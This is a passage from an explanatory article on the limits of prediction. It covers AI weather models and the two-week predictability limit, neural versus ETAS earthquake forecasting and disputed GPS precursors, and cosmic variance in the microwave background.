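The new record is much coarser than ERA5. Its grid spacing is about 112 km, so each cell covers roughly 14 of ERA5's. Its hurricanes are too weak, the driest parts of its atmosphere are too humid, and its small-scale winds are too calm. Its temperatures in some polar regions also differ noticeably from ERA5's. A finer grid should help with the hurricanes, but perhaps less where there are few observations.

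Forecasting directly from observations can also be fragile. When ECMWF withheld some observations from a very early version of its system, the forecasts deteriorated up to 100 times as much as the physics model's. If some satellite data are missing, 4D-Var can rely more on the previous forecast, whereas a network may never have learned to forecast without them. Possible remedies include leaving out data at random during training and retraining the network after an instrument fails, but ECMWF has yet to show that they work.

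A reanalysis is therefore no longer essential for reconstructing large-scale weather, but ERA5 remains more detailed and ECMWF is continuing with ERA6. Other groups are trying to replace only part of the traditional process. *HealDA* (Gupta and Brenowitz, 2026) describes a network that turns observations into initial conditions for existing AI forecasting models.

### Places with few weather stations

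WeatherNext 3 can predict temperature and humidity near the ground for any point on Earth, but Rasp and colleagues found strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, where there are few direct observations to learn from. It learned to make these predictions from the observations of about 5,000 airport weather stations, some 15,000 other stations (mainly in Europe and North America), and about 3,000 ship and buoy reports an hour.

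They greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses, so the network learned from a physics model's estimate in places without stations.

The researchers had set aside 5% of the land stations for testing, and the pseudo-stations did not worsen predictions there. But they chose the test stations at random from the existing networks, so most are in well-observed regions. The results therefore give little evidence about accuracy in an Andean valley that has never had a thermometer. Installing a few thermometers there would provide both a test and better training data.

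### Is there a two-week limit?

Better initial conditions may not extend forecasts indefinitely. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at small scales, so each halving of the initial error gains less time than the last. If the first halving gains a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, all the halvings together can never gain more than two days. If errors instead doubled every day, whatever their size, each halving would gain a full day, and good enough measurements could extend a forecast as far as anyone wanted.

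This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Within 6 to 12 hours, a tiny error changes where individual storm clouds form. It then spreads through waves in the air and the outflow from the cloud tops. After about two weeks, it affects even the largest weather patterns.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) use GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to challenge the predictability limit. They started a forecast from ERA5, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the initial conditions had contributed to the error. They then adjusted all the numbers slightly and repeated the process many times. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020.

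The adjustments reduced the mean squared error at day ten by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases that the researchers optimized over 32 days, the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33. The method requires knowing the weather it predicts, so these were not real forecasts. The result shows that initial conditions exist from which GraphCast stays close to the real weather for about a month.

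Some evidence suggests that those initial conditions are closer to the truth and do not merely compensate for GraphCast's faults. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

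But the adjustments worked much less well in another model, Pangu-Weather. At day four they reduced its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the gap may be because Pangu-Weather uses fewer of the adjusted inputs. Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments partly correct for GraphCast's own errors.

Selz and Craig tested whether AI models reproduce the butterfly effect. They ran six AI models and a physics model called ICON from nearly identical initial conditions for June 26, 2021, with differences a thousandth the size of the usual uncertainty. In the most detailed ICON simulation, which could represent large storm clouds directly, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining.

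None of the AI models reproduced this behavior consistently. In some, the small differences grew no faster than large ones, which would imply that predictability has no limit. Others showed rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise unrelated to rain. The noise disappeared in two models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, when the researchers ran them on a different type of processor. ICON's forecasts reached a limit at about 12 to 13 days, by the researchers' chosen threshold.

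Selz and Craig think the training data are the likely cause. The error in an analysis is about a thousand times as large as the differences they tested, so a network trained on analyses has no examples of how such small differences grow. They conclude that physics models are more reliable on this question.

Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing growth differently. GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month without this growth, so they suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. Nobody can test this directly, because the real atmosphere can't be run twice from almost the same state. ICON at least represents the storm clouds in which the rapid growth begins, while GraphCast needs hindsight to stay skillful for a month. The evidence therefore favors a limit of roughly two weeks for detailed weather. The largest and slowest patterns may be predictable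 for longer, as *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues. An AI model that repeatedly made skillful daily forecasts 25 days ahead, without hindsight, would be strong evidence against the limit.

Forecasts can still improve a great deal before they reach two weeks. The butterfly effect dominates only when errors in the initial conditions fall to about a tenth of their present size. According to an ECMWF presentation, Craig estimated in 2025 that better models could add one to two days of skill, and better initial conditions four to five. AI could provide some of those four to five days by making better use of existing observations, and new instruments could provide more.

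### What made weather a favorable case

Forecasters can check their predictions every day. The six-week comparison between WeatherNext 3 and AIFS included 84 starting times, each with results from around the world, whereas a wheat breeder waits a year for one harvest. The weather changes quickly enough to provide many independent samples. If a region's weather has little to do with its weather ten days earlier, the 44 years from 1979 to 2022 contain about 1,600 nearly independent examples for that region. Networks can also apply what they learn from a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere.

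Known physics mattered as much as the amount of data. Meteorologists had equations good enough to fill the gaps between observations, and enough observations to keep the results close to reality. Oceanographers know the equations for seawater too, but they have so few measurements of the deep ocean that a network trained on a reanalysis of it would learn mostly the assumptions built into the physics model.

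## Earthquake forecasting: more data, little more foresight

Seismologists cannot measure the stress on most faults at the depths where large earthquakes begin, often 10 km or more. Weather forecasters, by comparison, can measure much of the atmosphere before they calculate what it will do next. Seismologists work mainly from catalogs of the times, places and magnitudes of past earthquakes. Better software has produced some catalogs with about ten times as many earthquakes, but forecasts have improved only slightly.

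### Prediction and forecasting

An earthquake prediction has to get the time, place and magnitude right (Owen 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*), and all three need to be fairly specific. Scientific American's *We May Never Predict Earthquakes, but We Can Make Them Less Deadly* gives the example of predicting that California will have an earthquake in 2023, which was certain to come true but useless because California has many small earthquakes every day. Nobody has a method that produces useful predictions.

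A forecast gives a probability instead, such as a 2% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake near a certain town in the next week. Seismologists cannot tell from one week whether the forecast was right, but if they issue 1,000 such forecasts, about 20 should be followed by an earthquake of that size.

Forecasts are most useful after a large earthquake, when the chance of another is far above normal. Even then, the chance of a larger one is usually low. In March 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan two days before the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake. Seismologists recognized it as a foreshock only after the larger one, because foreshocks look like ordinary earthquakes. Instruments had also recorded slow slip on the fault, yet Uchida and Bürgmann conclude in *A Decade of Lessons Learned from the 2011 Tohoku-Oki Earthquake* that predicting such events still appears impossible.

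### How software enlarged the catalogs

To add an earthquake to a catalog, seismologists first find when its P-waves and S-waves reached each station, a step they call picking. They then match picks from several stations to the same earthquake and calculate its location and magnitude. Older programs pick a wave when the shaking suddenly rises above its recent average, so they miss many small earthquakes, whose waves barely rise above the noise.

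Neural networks can recognize much weaker arrivals. Weiqiang Zhu and Gregory Beroza trained one called PhaseNet on arrivals that analysts in northern California had marked over three decades. It gives the probability that a P-wave or an S-wave is arriving at each hundredth of a second in a recording. In 2021 Yen Joe Tan and colleagues used a network of this kind on recordings from 139 stations in central Italy. They found about 900,000 earthquakes in one year, roughly ten times as many as the national monitoring agency had listed.

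Template matching, which needs no neural network, can produce a similar increase. A program slides the recording of a known earthquake along years of data and looks for weaker near-copies. In 2019 Zachary Ross and colleagues applied this method to southern California recordings from 2008 to 2017. The catalog grew from about 180,000 earthquakes to 1.81 million, without any new stations.

### Why the extra earthquakes are small

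The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how the number of earthquakes depends on their size:

log₁₀ N = a − b × M

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger, and a depends on how active the region is. The value of b is usually close to 1, so there are about ten times as many earthquakes above magnitude 2 as above magnitude 3. For example, one catalog that Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) use in *EarthquakeNPP* contains 14,491 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more and 142,616 of magnitude 2 or more for southern California from 1985 to 2019.

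Both totals include the same few earthquakes above magnitude 7, such as those at Landers in 1992 and Ridgecrest in 2019. Detecting events one magnitude smaller makes the catalog ten times as long but adds no large earthquakes, because existing stations already detect those. Seismologists would have to wait about another 35 years to double the number of large earthquakes recorded in this region.

Small earthquakes can still be useful. They trace the shapes of faults and show how quickly an aftershock sequence is growing. But many are missing from catalogs when they would be most informative, because the shaking from a large earthquake hides them. By one formula that Stockman and colleagues use, a catalog is complete only above about magnitude 5.25 about 15 minutes after a magnitude 7 earthquake, and above about 3.25 a day after it.

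### The ETAS model

The standard forecasting model is ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. In this model, every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn, much as infected people pass on a disease. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it. Leaving out location, the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is:

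λ(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

The background rate, μ, covers earthquakes not triggered by earlier ones. The sum adds the aftershocks expected from each earlier earthquake, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalog, and researchers fit K, α, c and p to past data. If α is 1, an earthquake one magnitude larger triggers ten times as many aftershocks. The value of p is close to 1, so the number of aftershocks per day is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the earthquake.

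Suppose a region normally has 0.1 earthquakes a day above magnitude 3, and a magnitude 6 earthquake is triggering 10 a day one day later. With p equal to 1, it will trigger about 1 a day after ten days and 0.1 a day after 100 days, which equals the background rate. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, the triggered rate would take about 1,000 days to fall to that level.

The full model also makes aftershocks less likely farther from the earlier earthquake. In the model, an earthquake can only raise the rate of later ones, although a real earthquake can also relieve stress and make others less likely. The model usually spreads aftershocks equally in all directions, while real aftershocks tend to line up along faults.

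ETAS also draws each magnitude at random from the Gutenberg–Richter law, regardless of earlier earthquakes. A magnitude 7 earthquake becomes more likely during an active sequence only because earthquakes of every size do. The chance that the next earthquake will be unusually large, given that one occurs, stays the same.

### Neural point processes and their scores

A neural point process replaces most of the ETAS formula with a neural network. The network takes a list of recent earthquakes and calculates how likely another is at each later time and, in some versions, each place. It could learn patterns that ETAS leaves out, such as the direction of a fault or a changing background rate.

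Researchers compare such models by their log-likelihood. For each earthquake in the test period, they take the logarithm of the rate the model gave for that time and place. They add up these logarithms and subtract the total number of earthquakes the model forecast. A model scores well if it gives high rates where and when earthquakes occurred, but the subtraction lowers its score if it gives high rates everywhere.

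The information gain per earthquake of model A over model B is:

G = (ln L_A − ln L_B) / N

Here ln L is a model's log-likelihood and N is the number of earthquakes in the test. If both models forecast the same total number of earthquakes, but A's rate is twice B's whenever an earthquake occurs, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. A gain of 0.1 means that A assigned each observed earthquake about 11% more probability, on average.

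### The EarthquakeNPP benchmark

Stockman and colleagues tested five neural point processes against ETAS on California earthquake data from 1971 to 2021. Earlier work had made positive claims about using all five on earthquakes, but nobody had compared them with ETAS. The catalogs ranged from the whole state above magnitude 2.5 to the San Jacinto fault zone above magnitude 0.6. The researchers trained the models on the earlier years of each catalog and tested them on later ones.

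Three of the networks, NSTPP, DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP, provide a log-likelihood. They came close to ETAS in forecasting the timing of earthquakes on most catalogs and were slightly better on some. ETAS forecast location better than all three on every catalog.

The other two, SMASH and DSTPP, simulate sequences of earthquakes. The researchers evaluated them with tests from the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that compares forecasting models. At the start of each day, a model simulated the next 24 hours 10,000 times. It failed that day's number test if the actual number of earthquakes was too far outside the range of its simulations. The table gives the percentage of days each model passed. A perfectly calibrated model would pass on about 95% of days.

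| Catalog | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of California | 95.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Southern California | 92.6 | 69.6 | 27.4 |
| San Jacinto, magnitude 1.0 and above | 95.4 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| Salton Sea, magnitude 1.0 and above | 93.6 | 75.8 | 87.7 |
| San Jacinto, magnitude 0.6 and above | 88.3 | 69.3 | 0.5 |

ETAS also passed the location test more often than either network on every catalog. Stockman and colleagues conclude that none of the five outperformed ETAS and that current versions are not ready for practical forecasting.

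The comparison is weaker evidence of what neural networks could achieve, because none of the five used earthquakes' magnitudes, so they treated a magnitude 7 earthquake the same as a magnitude 3 one. DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP also used as few as 20 past earthquakes, while ETAS used the whole history. As one would expect, the networks did worst against ETAS during large sequences. They did best in quiet periods, when they could follow changes in the background rate, which ETAS treats as constant.

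ETAS has plenty of room for improvement too. It failed to capture the most active days, and after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake near the Mexican border in 2010, both ETAS and the two generative networks initially predicted too few aftershocks. The southern California tests also suggest that data on small earthquakes are useful for forecasting. When the researchers lowered the minimum magnitude from 3 to 2, the networks' timing forecasts improved relative to ETAS.

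### Data leakage in an earlier test

Earlier results had made neural networks look much better. In 2021 Ricky Chen and colleagues released a Japanese earthquake dataset that other developers used to test their models. Chen's group had cut the record into month-long pieces and assigned them alternately to training and testing, so some of the training data was more recent than the test data.

This is an example of data leakage, in which training gives a model information that a real forecaster would not have. If a large earthquake strikes in a test month and its aftershocks continue into the following training month, a network trained on those aftershocks has indirectly learned where the large earthquake happened.

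The dataset also left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, a period that included the Tohoku earthquake and most of its aftershocks. Stockman and colleagues restored the missing months and tested the models only on later years. The table shows the models' information gain over a constant-rate model.

| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| NSTPP | 11.26 | 1.99 |
| DeepSTPP | 11.77 | 2.95 |
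| AutoSTPP | 12.16 | 2.76 |

Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from leakage. The corrected dataset is still flawed because from 2009 onward it contains only earthquakes above magnitude 4.

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) describes another way to make a network look too good. The researchers had at first fitted ETAS, their baseline, to an unfiltered catalog, which unfairly favored the network.

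### Studies that found gains

Other studies have found modest improvements. *Using Deep Learning for Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* (2023) introduced RECAST, a neural network that forecasts the timing of earthquakes. In southern California, it did better than a version of ETAS that ignores locations when trained on more than about 10,000 earthquakes.

Stockman and colleagues found a similar advantage in the Central Apennines of Italy, using Tan's enlarged catalog. Stockman's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), reports a significant information gain over ETAS when the network could use data on very small earthquakes. Some of this advantage may come from ETAS's weaknesses, because fitting it to a catalog that is missing many small earthquakes biases its forecasts.

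Zlydenko, Elidan and colleagues (2023), in *A neural encoder for earthquake rate forecasting*, included locations as well. Their network achieved over 4% more information gain per earthquake than ETAS and learned directional patterns that resembled fault lines. If ETAS had a hypothetical gain of 3 over a constant rate, 4% more would be 0.12, and the network would have given each earthquake about 13% more probability on average, which is far from enough to turn a forecast into a prediction.

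The same network ran 1,000 times faster. Speed matters after a large earthquake, when ETAS needs many simulations to show how the sequence might develop. *Deep Learning for Higher-Order Aftershock Forecasting in Near-Real-Time* (Mizrahi and Jozinović, 2024) trained a network to imitate ETAS for this reason. The network's results on simulated data were very similar to those of ETAS, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster.

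Neural networks have also begun to compete with official forecasts. *Benchmarking and Adapting Neural Point Processes for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Werner, Stockman and colleagues, 2025) compares their forecasts with those of the US Geological Survey (USGS) for earthquake sequences in Ridgecrest and Puerto Rico. In preliminary results, some networks were marginally better on timing, while the generative ones did worse.

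### Newer models from 2026

In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in a model called Fusion. Its neural network takes as input the 20 most recent earthquakes and the number of earthquakes expected under ETAS. They tested Fusion on the Central Apennines sequence, using small earthquakes as inputs but scoring only its forecasts for magnitude 3 and above.

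When its inputs included earthquakes down to about magnitude 1.2, Fusion forecast the timing of the larger earthquakes better than ETAS or a purely neural model. In the three test periods, it assigned a higher probability than ETAS to 55% to 58% of these larger earthquakes, though the researchers chose settings that favored the network for this comparison. Most of the advantage disappeared when they left out earthquakes below about magnitude 2.3. Fusion also had the best timing scores on five California catalogs when it could use their smallest earthquakes.

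Fusion forecast magnitudes no better than the Gutenberg–Richter law did. Small earthquakes helped the model forecast when the next magnitude 3 earthquake would occur, but not whether an earthquake would reach magnitude 3.5 or 6.5, which is the information a useful prediction would need most.

*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) introduces QuakeGen, a single model for the whole world. Its developers trained it on ordinary catalogs and tested it, without retraining, on eight sequences from Ross's enlarged catalog that followed earthquakes of magnitude 4.4 to 5.7. It was as accurate as ETAS models fitted to each region, but no more so. It could still help countries with too few records to fit their own model.

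### A possible GPS signal before large earthquakes

Catalogs contain only earthquakes, so they may miss slower movements that come before one. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet (2024) defend a claim they published in *Science* in 2023 that such movements precede large earthquakes. They suspected that faults slip slowly before they break, but too slightly for anyone to notice in the records of one earthquake, so they combined 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

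For each GPS station, they calculated which way slow slip at the earthquake's starting point would move it. They then measured how well its actual movement matched that direction, gave more weight to stations with less noise and more expected movement, and added up the results. Random movements should mostly cancel out in the total. The total fluctuated for about 46 hours and then rose during the last two hours before the earthquakes. Only 0.03% of 100,000 randomly chosen periods showed a comparable rise. If the signal was real, the slow slip was equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 6.3 on average.

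Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon reanalyzed the data, as Owen reports. Errors in satellite orbits and delays in the atmosphere can make all the GPS stations in a region appear to move together. When Bradley and Hubbard estimated this shared noise and subtracted it, the rise disappeared.

Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate the noise. But they replied that real slip also moves distant stations slightly, so subtracting the shared movement might remove a genuine signal. When they added an artificial signal to real noise, the subtraction erased it. With noise from other periods, the subtraction generally made the artificial signal clearer, so it can hide a real signal but usually doesn't.

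Their other tests were also mixed. The rise was strongest when they assumed the correct locations for the earthquakes. But when they shuffled the expected movements among the stations, which should weaken a real signal, 6.5% of the shuffles gave a rise at least as strong, which is much weaker evidence than the original 0.03%. Three of the 90 earthquakes supplied 39% of the expected signal, and the rise was much weaker without them. Adding newer earthquakes, for a total of 109, made the rise somewhat stronger.

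Other instruments and methods have not confirmed the signal. In *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, Hirose, Kato and Kimura examined data from tiltmeters, which measure tiny changes in the slope of the ground. They found no acceleration in the last two hours before the Tohoku earthquake, so any slow slip must have been smaller than the equivalent of about magnitude 6.4. This rules out a very large precursor but not one of the average size that Bletery and Nocquet proposed.

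Data processing can easily create a false signal, as it did for the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 24 GPS stations and found apparent slip equivalent to a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in the last few hours before the rupture. The signal was stronger than anything in 192 comparison periods, and subtracting shared noise did not remove it. But the software had processed each day separately, which caused jumps at midnight, and the earthquake struck soon after one of them, at 1:17 a.m. Universal Time. When the researchers processed the days together, the signal disappeared.

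Shared noise and processing errors are therefore the more likely explanation for the rise, though neither side has settled the question.

### Other signs in old records

Researchers have reported other possible precursors in seismic records. In July 2026, TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* described a study that used machine learning to group related small earthquakes. Their pattern had changed weeks to months before some large earthquakes but not before others.

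Eric Beaucé and colleagues detected 191,000 earthquakes from the decade before the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake. According to Eos, their number rose and fell with tidal stress, but the correlation was significant only in the last few years of that decade. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) reports patterns in background seismic noise before several large earthquakes, including Tohoku, but does not claim to have found a signal suitable for prediction.

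All these studies started with earthquakes that had already happened. A warning system would also have to avoid false alarms at other times. Suppose instruments on one fault detected every real precursor and gave a false signal in 0.03% of two-hour periods. A year has about 4,400 such periods, so the system would raise about 130 false alarms per century. If the fault produced one large earthquake per century, less than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

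### Too few earthquakes, too little depth, or nothing to find

A shortage of large earthquakes would explain why the GPS result is hard to settle. If each earthquake's noise is independent, doubling the signal relative to the noise takes four times as many earthquakes, or 360 instead of 90. The first 90 occurred over about 20 years, so the other 270 would take about 60 years at the same rate. More GPS stations would shorten the wait only partly, because neighboring stations share much of their noise.

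Distance from the fault is also a serious problem. By a rough calculation, slow slip equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake would move a GPS station 100 km away by about a millimeter, while a single GPS position is uncertain by around a centimeter. The movement falls with the square of the distance, so a station 10 km away would move about 100 times as far. Paul Segall, a geophysicist at Stanford, told Owen that detecting precursors will be hard, "if not impossible", without precise instruments very near where the earthquake starts. Many of the largest earthquakes start under the seabed, where there are hardly any continuous GPS measurements.

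It is also possible that large earthquakes have no distinctive precursor. Each may begin like a small one and become large only because the break happens to spread to neighboring parts of the fault that are also close to failing. Fusion's failure to improve magnitude forecasts is consistent with this, though it used only catalog data. In laboratory experiments, slip accelerates before a fault breaks, but only for about a microsecond. Bletery and Nocquet point out that this phase could last much longer on natural faults, which are less uniform.

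The best test so far comes from Parkfield, California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had recurred every 22 years or so. In the 1980s, USGS scientists predicted another by 1993 and surrounded the fault with instruments. The earthquake came in September 2004. Malcolm Johnston and colleagues found that nearby borehole instruments recorded no accelerating strain in the weeks to seconds beforehand. Any slip just before the break was equivalent to an earthquake smaller than magnitude 2.2.

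This result suggests that there was no useful precursor to find at Parkfield, but it comes from only one earthquake, and a magnitude 9 may start differently. Catalogs provide broader evidence. Listing ten times as many small earthquakes has modestly improved forecasts of timing but not of magnitude, so another tenfold increase probably won't make prediction possible.

Earthquake catalogs may still yield better forecasts. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) divides the total predictability of earthquakes into the part that ETAS captures, the part a new model adds and the part that remains. Nobody knows the total, so a small gain over ETAS could mean either that the new model is poor or that little predictability remains. Very capable AI could help by searching existing records thoroughly for patterns. If it found little, the case for new kinds of measurement would be stronger.

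### Measurements that could settle it

To distinguish between the three explanations, seismologists would need sensitive strain measurements within a few kilometers of the starting points of many large earthquakes. The instruments would have to run for years, including quiet periods, and researchers would have to settle on their method of analysis before the earthquakes happened.

If slip regularly accelerated before large earthquakes but not before small ones or at other times, the main obstacle would have been the lack of nearby instruments. If the signal appeared only when data from many earthquakes were combined, the main problem would be the shortage of events, and it would still not be possible to warn of individual earthquakes. If the instruments recorded nothing unusual, as at Parkfield, before dozens of large earthquakes, slow slip would be ruled out as a useful warning sign, though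 a chemical or electrical one would remain possible.

Waiting for dozens of earthquakes on one land fault could take centuries, but some seabed faults break much more often. Parts of the Gofar fault in the eastern Pacific produce an earthquake of about magnitude 6 every five or six years. If researchers instrumented ten fault segments that each break about every six years, they could expect about 17 such earthquakes in a decade. They would still need to check the results against larger earthquakes elsewhere.

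## One sky and one Earth history

Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, and climate scientists cannot rerun the twentieth century. Both often want to know what usually happens, or what else could have happened, but they cannot collect more cases. Seismologists who need more large earthquakes can instrument more faults and wait.

### Cosmic variance

The cosmic microwave background is the oldest light astronomers can see. It dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe had cooled enough to become transparent, as Bucher (2026) explains in *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)*. Its temperature varies by about one part in 100,000 from one direction to another. Theories of the early universe predict how strong these variations should be at each angular size, averaged over all the skies that the same physics could have produced,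 but not where the warm and cool patches will be.

Cosmologists label angular sizes with a whole number, ℓ. The patches at a given ℓ are roughly 180/ℓ degrees across, and it takes 2ℓ + 1 independent numbers to describe them. In the standard theory, these numbers are random draws from a bell curve centered on zero. The theory predicts the curve's variance, which cosmologists call the power. Even a perfect map of the full sky provides only 2ℓ + 1 draws, so the fractional uncertainty in the power is at least:

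√(2/(2ℓ + 1))

| ℓ | Size of patches (degrees) | Independent numbers | Smallest possible uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18 | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 2,001 | 3% |

Averaging over neighboring values of ℓ helps much more at small sizes. The values from 900 to 1,100 provide about 400,000 numbers, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.2%. The values from 2 to 10 provide only 117, which leaves an uncertainty of 13%.

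NASA's COBE satellite, which discovered the variations in 1992, reached this limit for ℓ up to about 20 after four years of observing, according to *The Cosmic Microwave Background Anisotropy Experiments*. The later satellites WMAP and Planck, together with telescopes on the ground, have come close to it for ℓ up to about 4,000. Cosmologists have learned a great deal about small patches from these instruments, but the 63% uncertainty at ℓ = 2 has not changed since COBE.

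### Odd patterns on the largest scales

The measured power at ℓ = 2 is 219 square microkelvins, while the standard theory predicts an average of 1,060. Because the measurement uses only five numbers, the chance of a value at least that low is about 4%, so the low value could easily be luck.

Cosmologists have found several other oddities at large angles. The patterns at ℓ = 2 and ℓ = 3 line up with each other, and the temperature varies more in one half of the sky than in the other. Some researchers suspect new physics in the very early universe, and others think the patterns are flukes. A faulty instrument is an unlikely cause. Sanyal, Aluri and Shafieloo (2026), in *Examination of frequency and scale dependence of CMB hemispherical power asymmetry*, found the difference between the two halves in all seven maps they tested from WMAP and Planck.

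Better analysis has changed some of the evidence. Our own galaxy also emits microwaves, so researchers usually leave out about a quarter of the sky. *Nearly Full-Sky Low-Multipole Cosmic Microwave Background Temperature Anisotropy* (Herold, Addison and colleagues, 2025) used cleaner maps and left out only 1%. One oddity is that temperatures at points more than 60 degrees apart are almost unrelated. In the new analysis, the chance of this happening under the standard theory rose from about 0.2% to about 6%. The alignment became more surprising, because its probability fell from around 10% to around 0.1%.

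Researchers already use 99% of the sky, so they can add little more of it. They also chose these tests after seeing the patterns, which makes the probabilities hard to interpret. If they had looked for 50 unrelated kinds of oddity, each with a 0.27% chance of appearing, they would have had a 13% chance of finding at least one. A more precise map of the same temperatures would show the same patterns, so it would not settle whether they arose by chance.

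### Polarization and distant viewpoints

Cosmologists can get new samples from the light's polarization, the direction in which its waves vibrate. The polarization depends partly on the same early variations as the temperature, but some of it is independent. At ℓ = 2 it provides five more numbers, which would reduce the uncertainty only from 63% to 45% even if all five were independent.

Planck's polarization measurements were too noisy to show whether the anomalies are a fluke. LiteBIRD, a Japanese-led satellite due to launch in the 2030s, should come close to the cosmic variance limit. Banday, Gimeno-Amo and colleagues (2025), in *LiteBIRD Science Goals and Forecasts. E-mode Anomalies*, simulated how well it could test this. Their best tests, which combine temperature and polarization, had about an even chance of ruling out the fluke explanation at 99% confidence. The simulations left out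 instrument noise and emission from our galaxy, so the real chance is probably lower. One advantage is that researchers can choose these tests before seeing the data.

Maps of galaxies also add samples. They cover three dimensions instead of two, so in principle they contain far more information. But most of that information is about smaller scales, and researchers need models of how galaxies form to interpret it.

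Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb proposed a more unusual method in 1997. Hot gas in a distant galaxy cluster scatters the background light that reaches it. If that light has an ℓ = 2 pattern as seen from the cluster, the scattered light becomes slightly polarized. Astronomers on Earth could measure the polarization to learn part of what an observer in the cluster would see.

Nearby clusters receive light from almost the same regions as Earth, so they add few independent samples. Bunn (2006), in *Probing the Universe on Gigaparsec Scales*, calculated that a survey of distant clusters would provide some information about the largest scales beyond what our own sky already shows.

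The signal is only about 40 billionths of a degree. In *Constraints on the remote quadrupole field from the polarized Sunyaev Zel'dovich effect*, Krywonos, Johnson and colleagues (2026) searched for it by combining background maps with maps of galaxies. On a scale where the expected signal is 1, they measured 1.02 with an error of 2.64, so they did not detect it. They forecast that future data could shrink the error to roughly 0.9, still almost as large as the signal.

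### Rare events in a short record

The ERA5 reanalysis covers 86 full years, from 1940 to 2025. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance that it is absent from the whole record is:

0.99⁸⁶ ≈ 0.42

A once-in-a-century storm at a particular place therefore has a 42% chance of being missing from the record. Many AI weather models were trained only on data since 1979, and a 43-year record has a 65% chance of missing such a storm. A record must cover about 300 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

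Even after seeing the event once, we know little about how common it is. One storm in 86 years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average gap of about 15 to 3,400 years. Engineers who design a dam for the worst flood in a thousand years have this problem at every site, and they can't solve it by analyzing the local record alone.

A model trained on data from the whole world can learn from more rare storms than one trained on data from a single place. If 100 places had independent weather, about 58 of them would have at least one once-in-a-century storm over 86 years.

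### AI forecasts of unprecedented weather

In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that three AI models underestimated how often weather records were broken and by how much. ECMWF's physics model did better. The AI models' errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins, which Zhang's group took as a sign that such models cannot extrapolate beyond their training data.

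Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. The three AI models each give a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best forecast for tomorrow is 38 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The chance of a new record is about 16%, but the average is still below the record. If researchers examine only the days that broke records, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too cool. A fairer test uses models that produce many possible forecasts and measures the probability they assigned to a record.

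Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, did this for heat records over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every one of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction fixed much of the problem, lowering ECMWF's figure to 9% to 16%. WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities for records than the corrected forecasts did.

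*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models with ECMWF's forecasts for the same year. All four models' forecasts of heat and cold records were better than ECMWF's when judged against ERA5, but the results for wind were mixed. For heat, the AI models' advantage was largest for temperatures far beyond the old records, though only 28 grid-cell readings were that extreme. This was partly because ECMWF's two-day forecasts predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred. The AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

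The results also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. When the researchers used ECMWF's own analyses instead of ERA5, three of the four AI models mostly lost their advantage for heat that only just broke the record.

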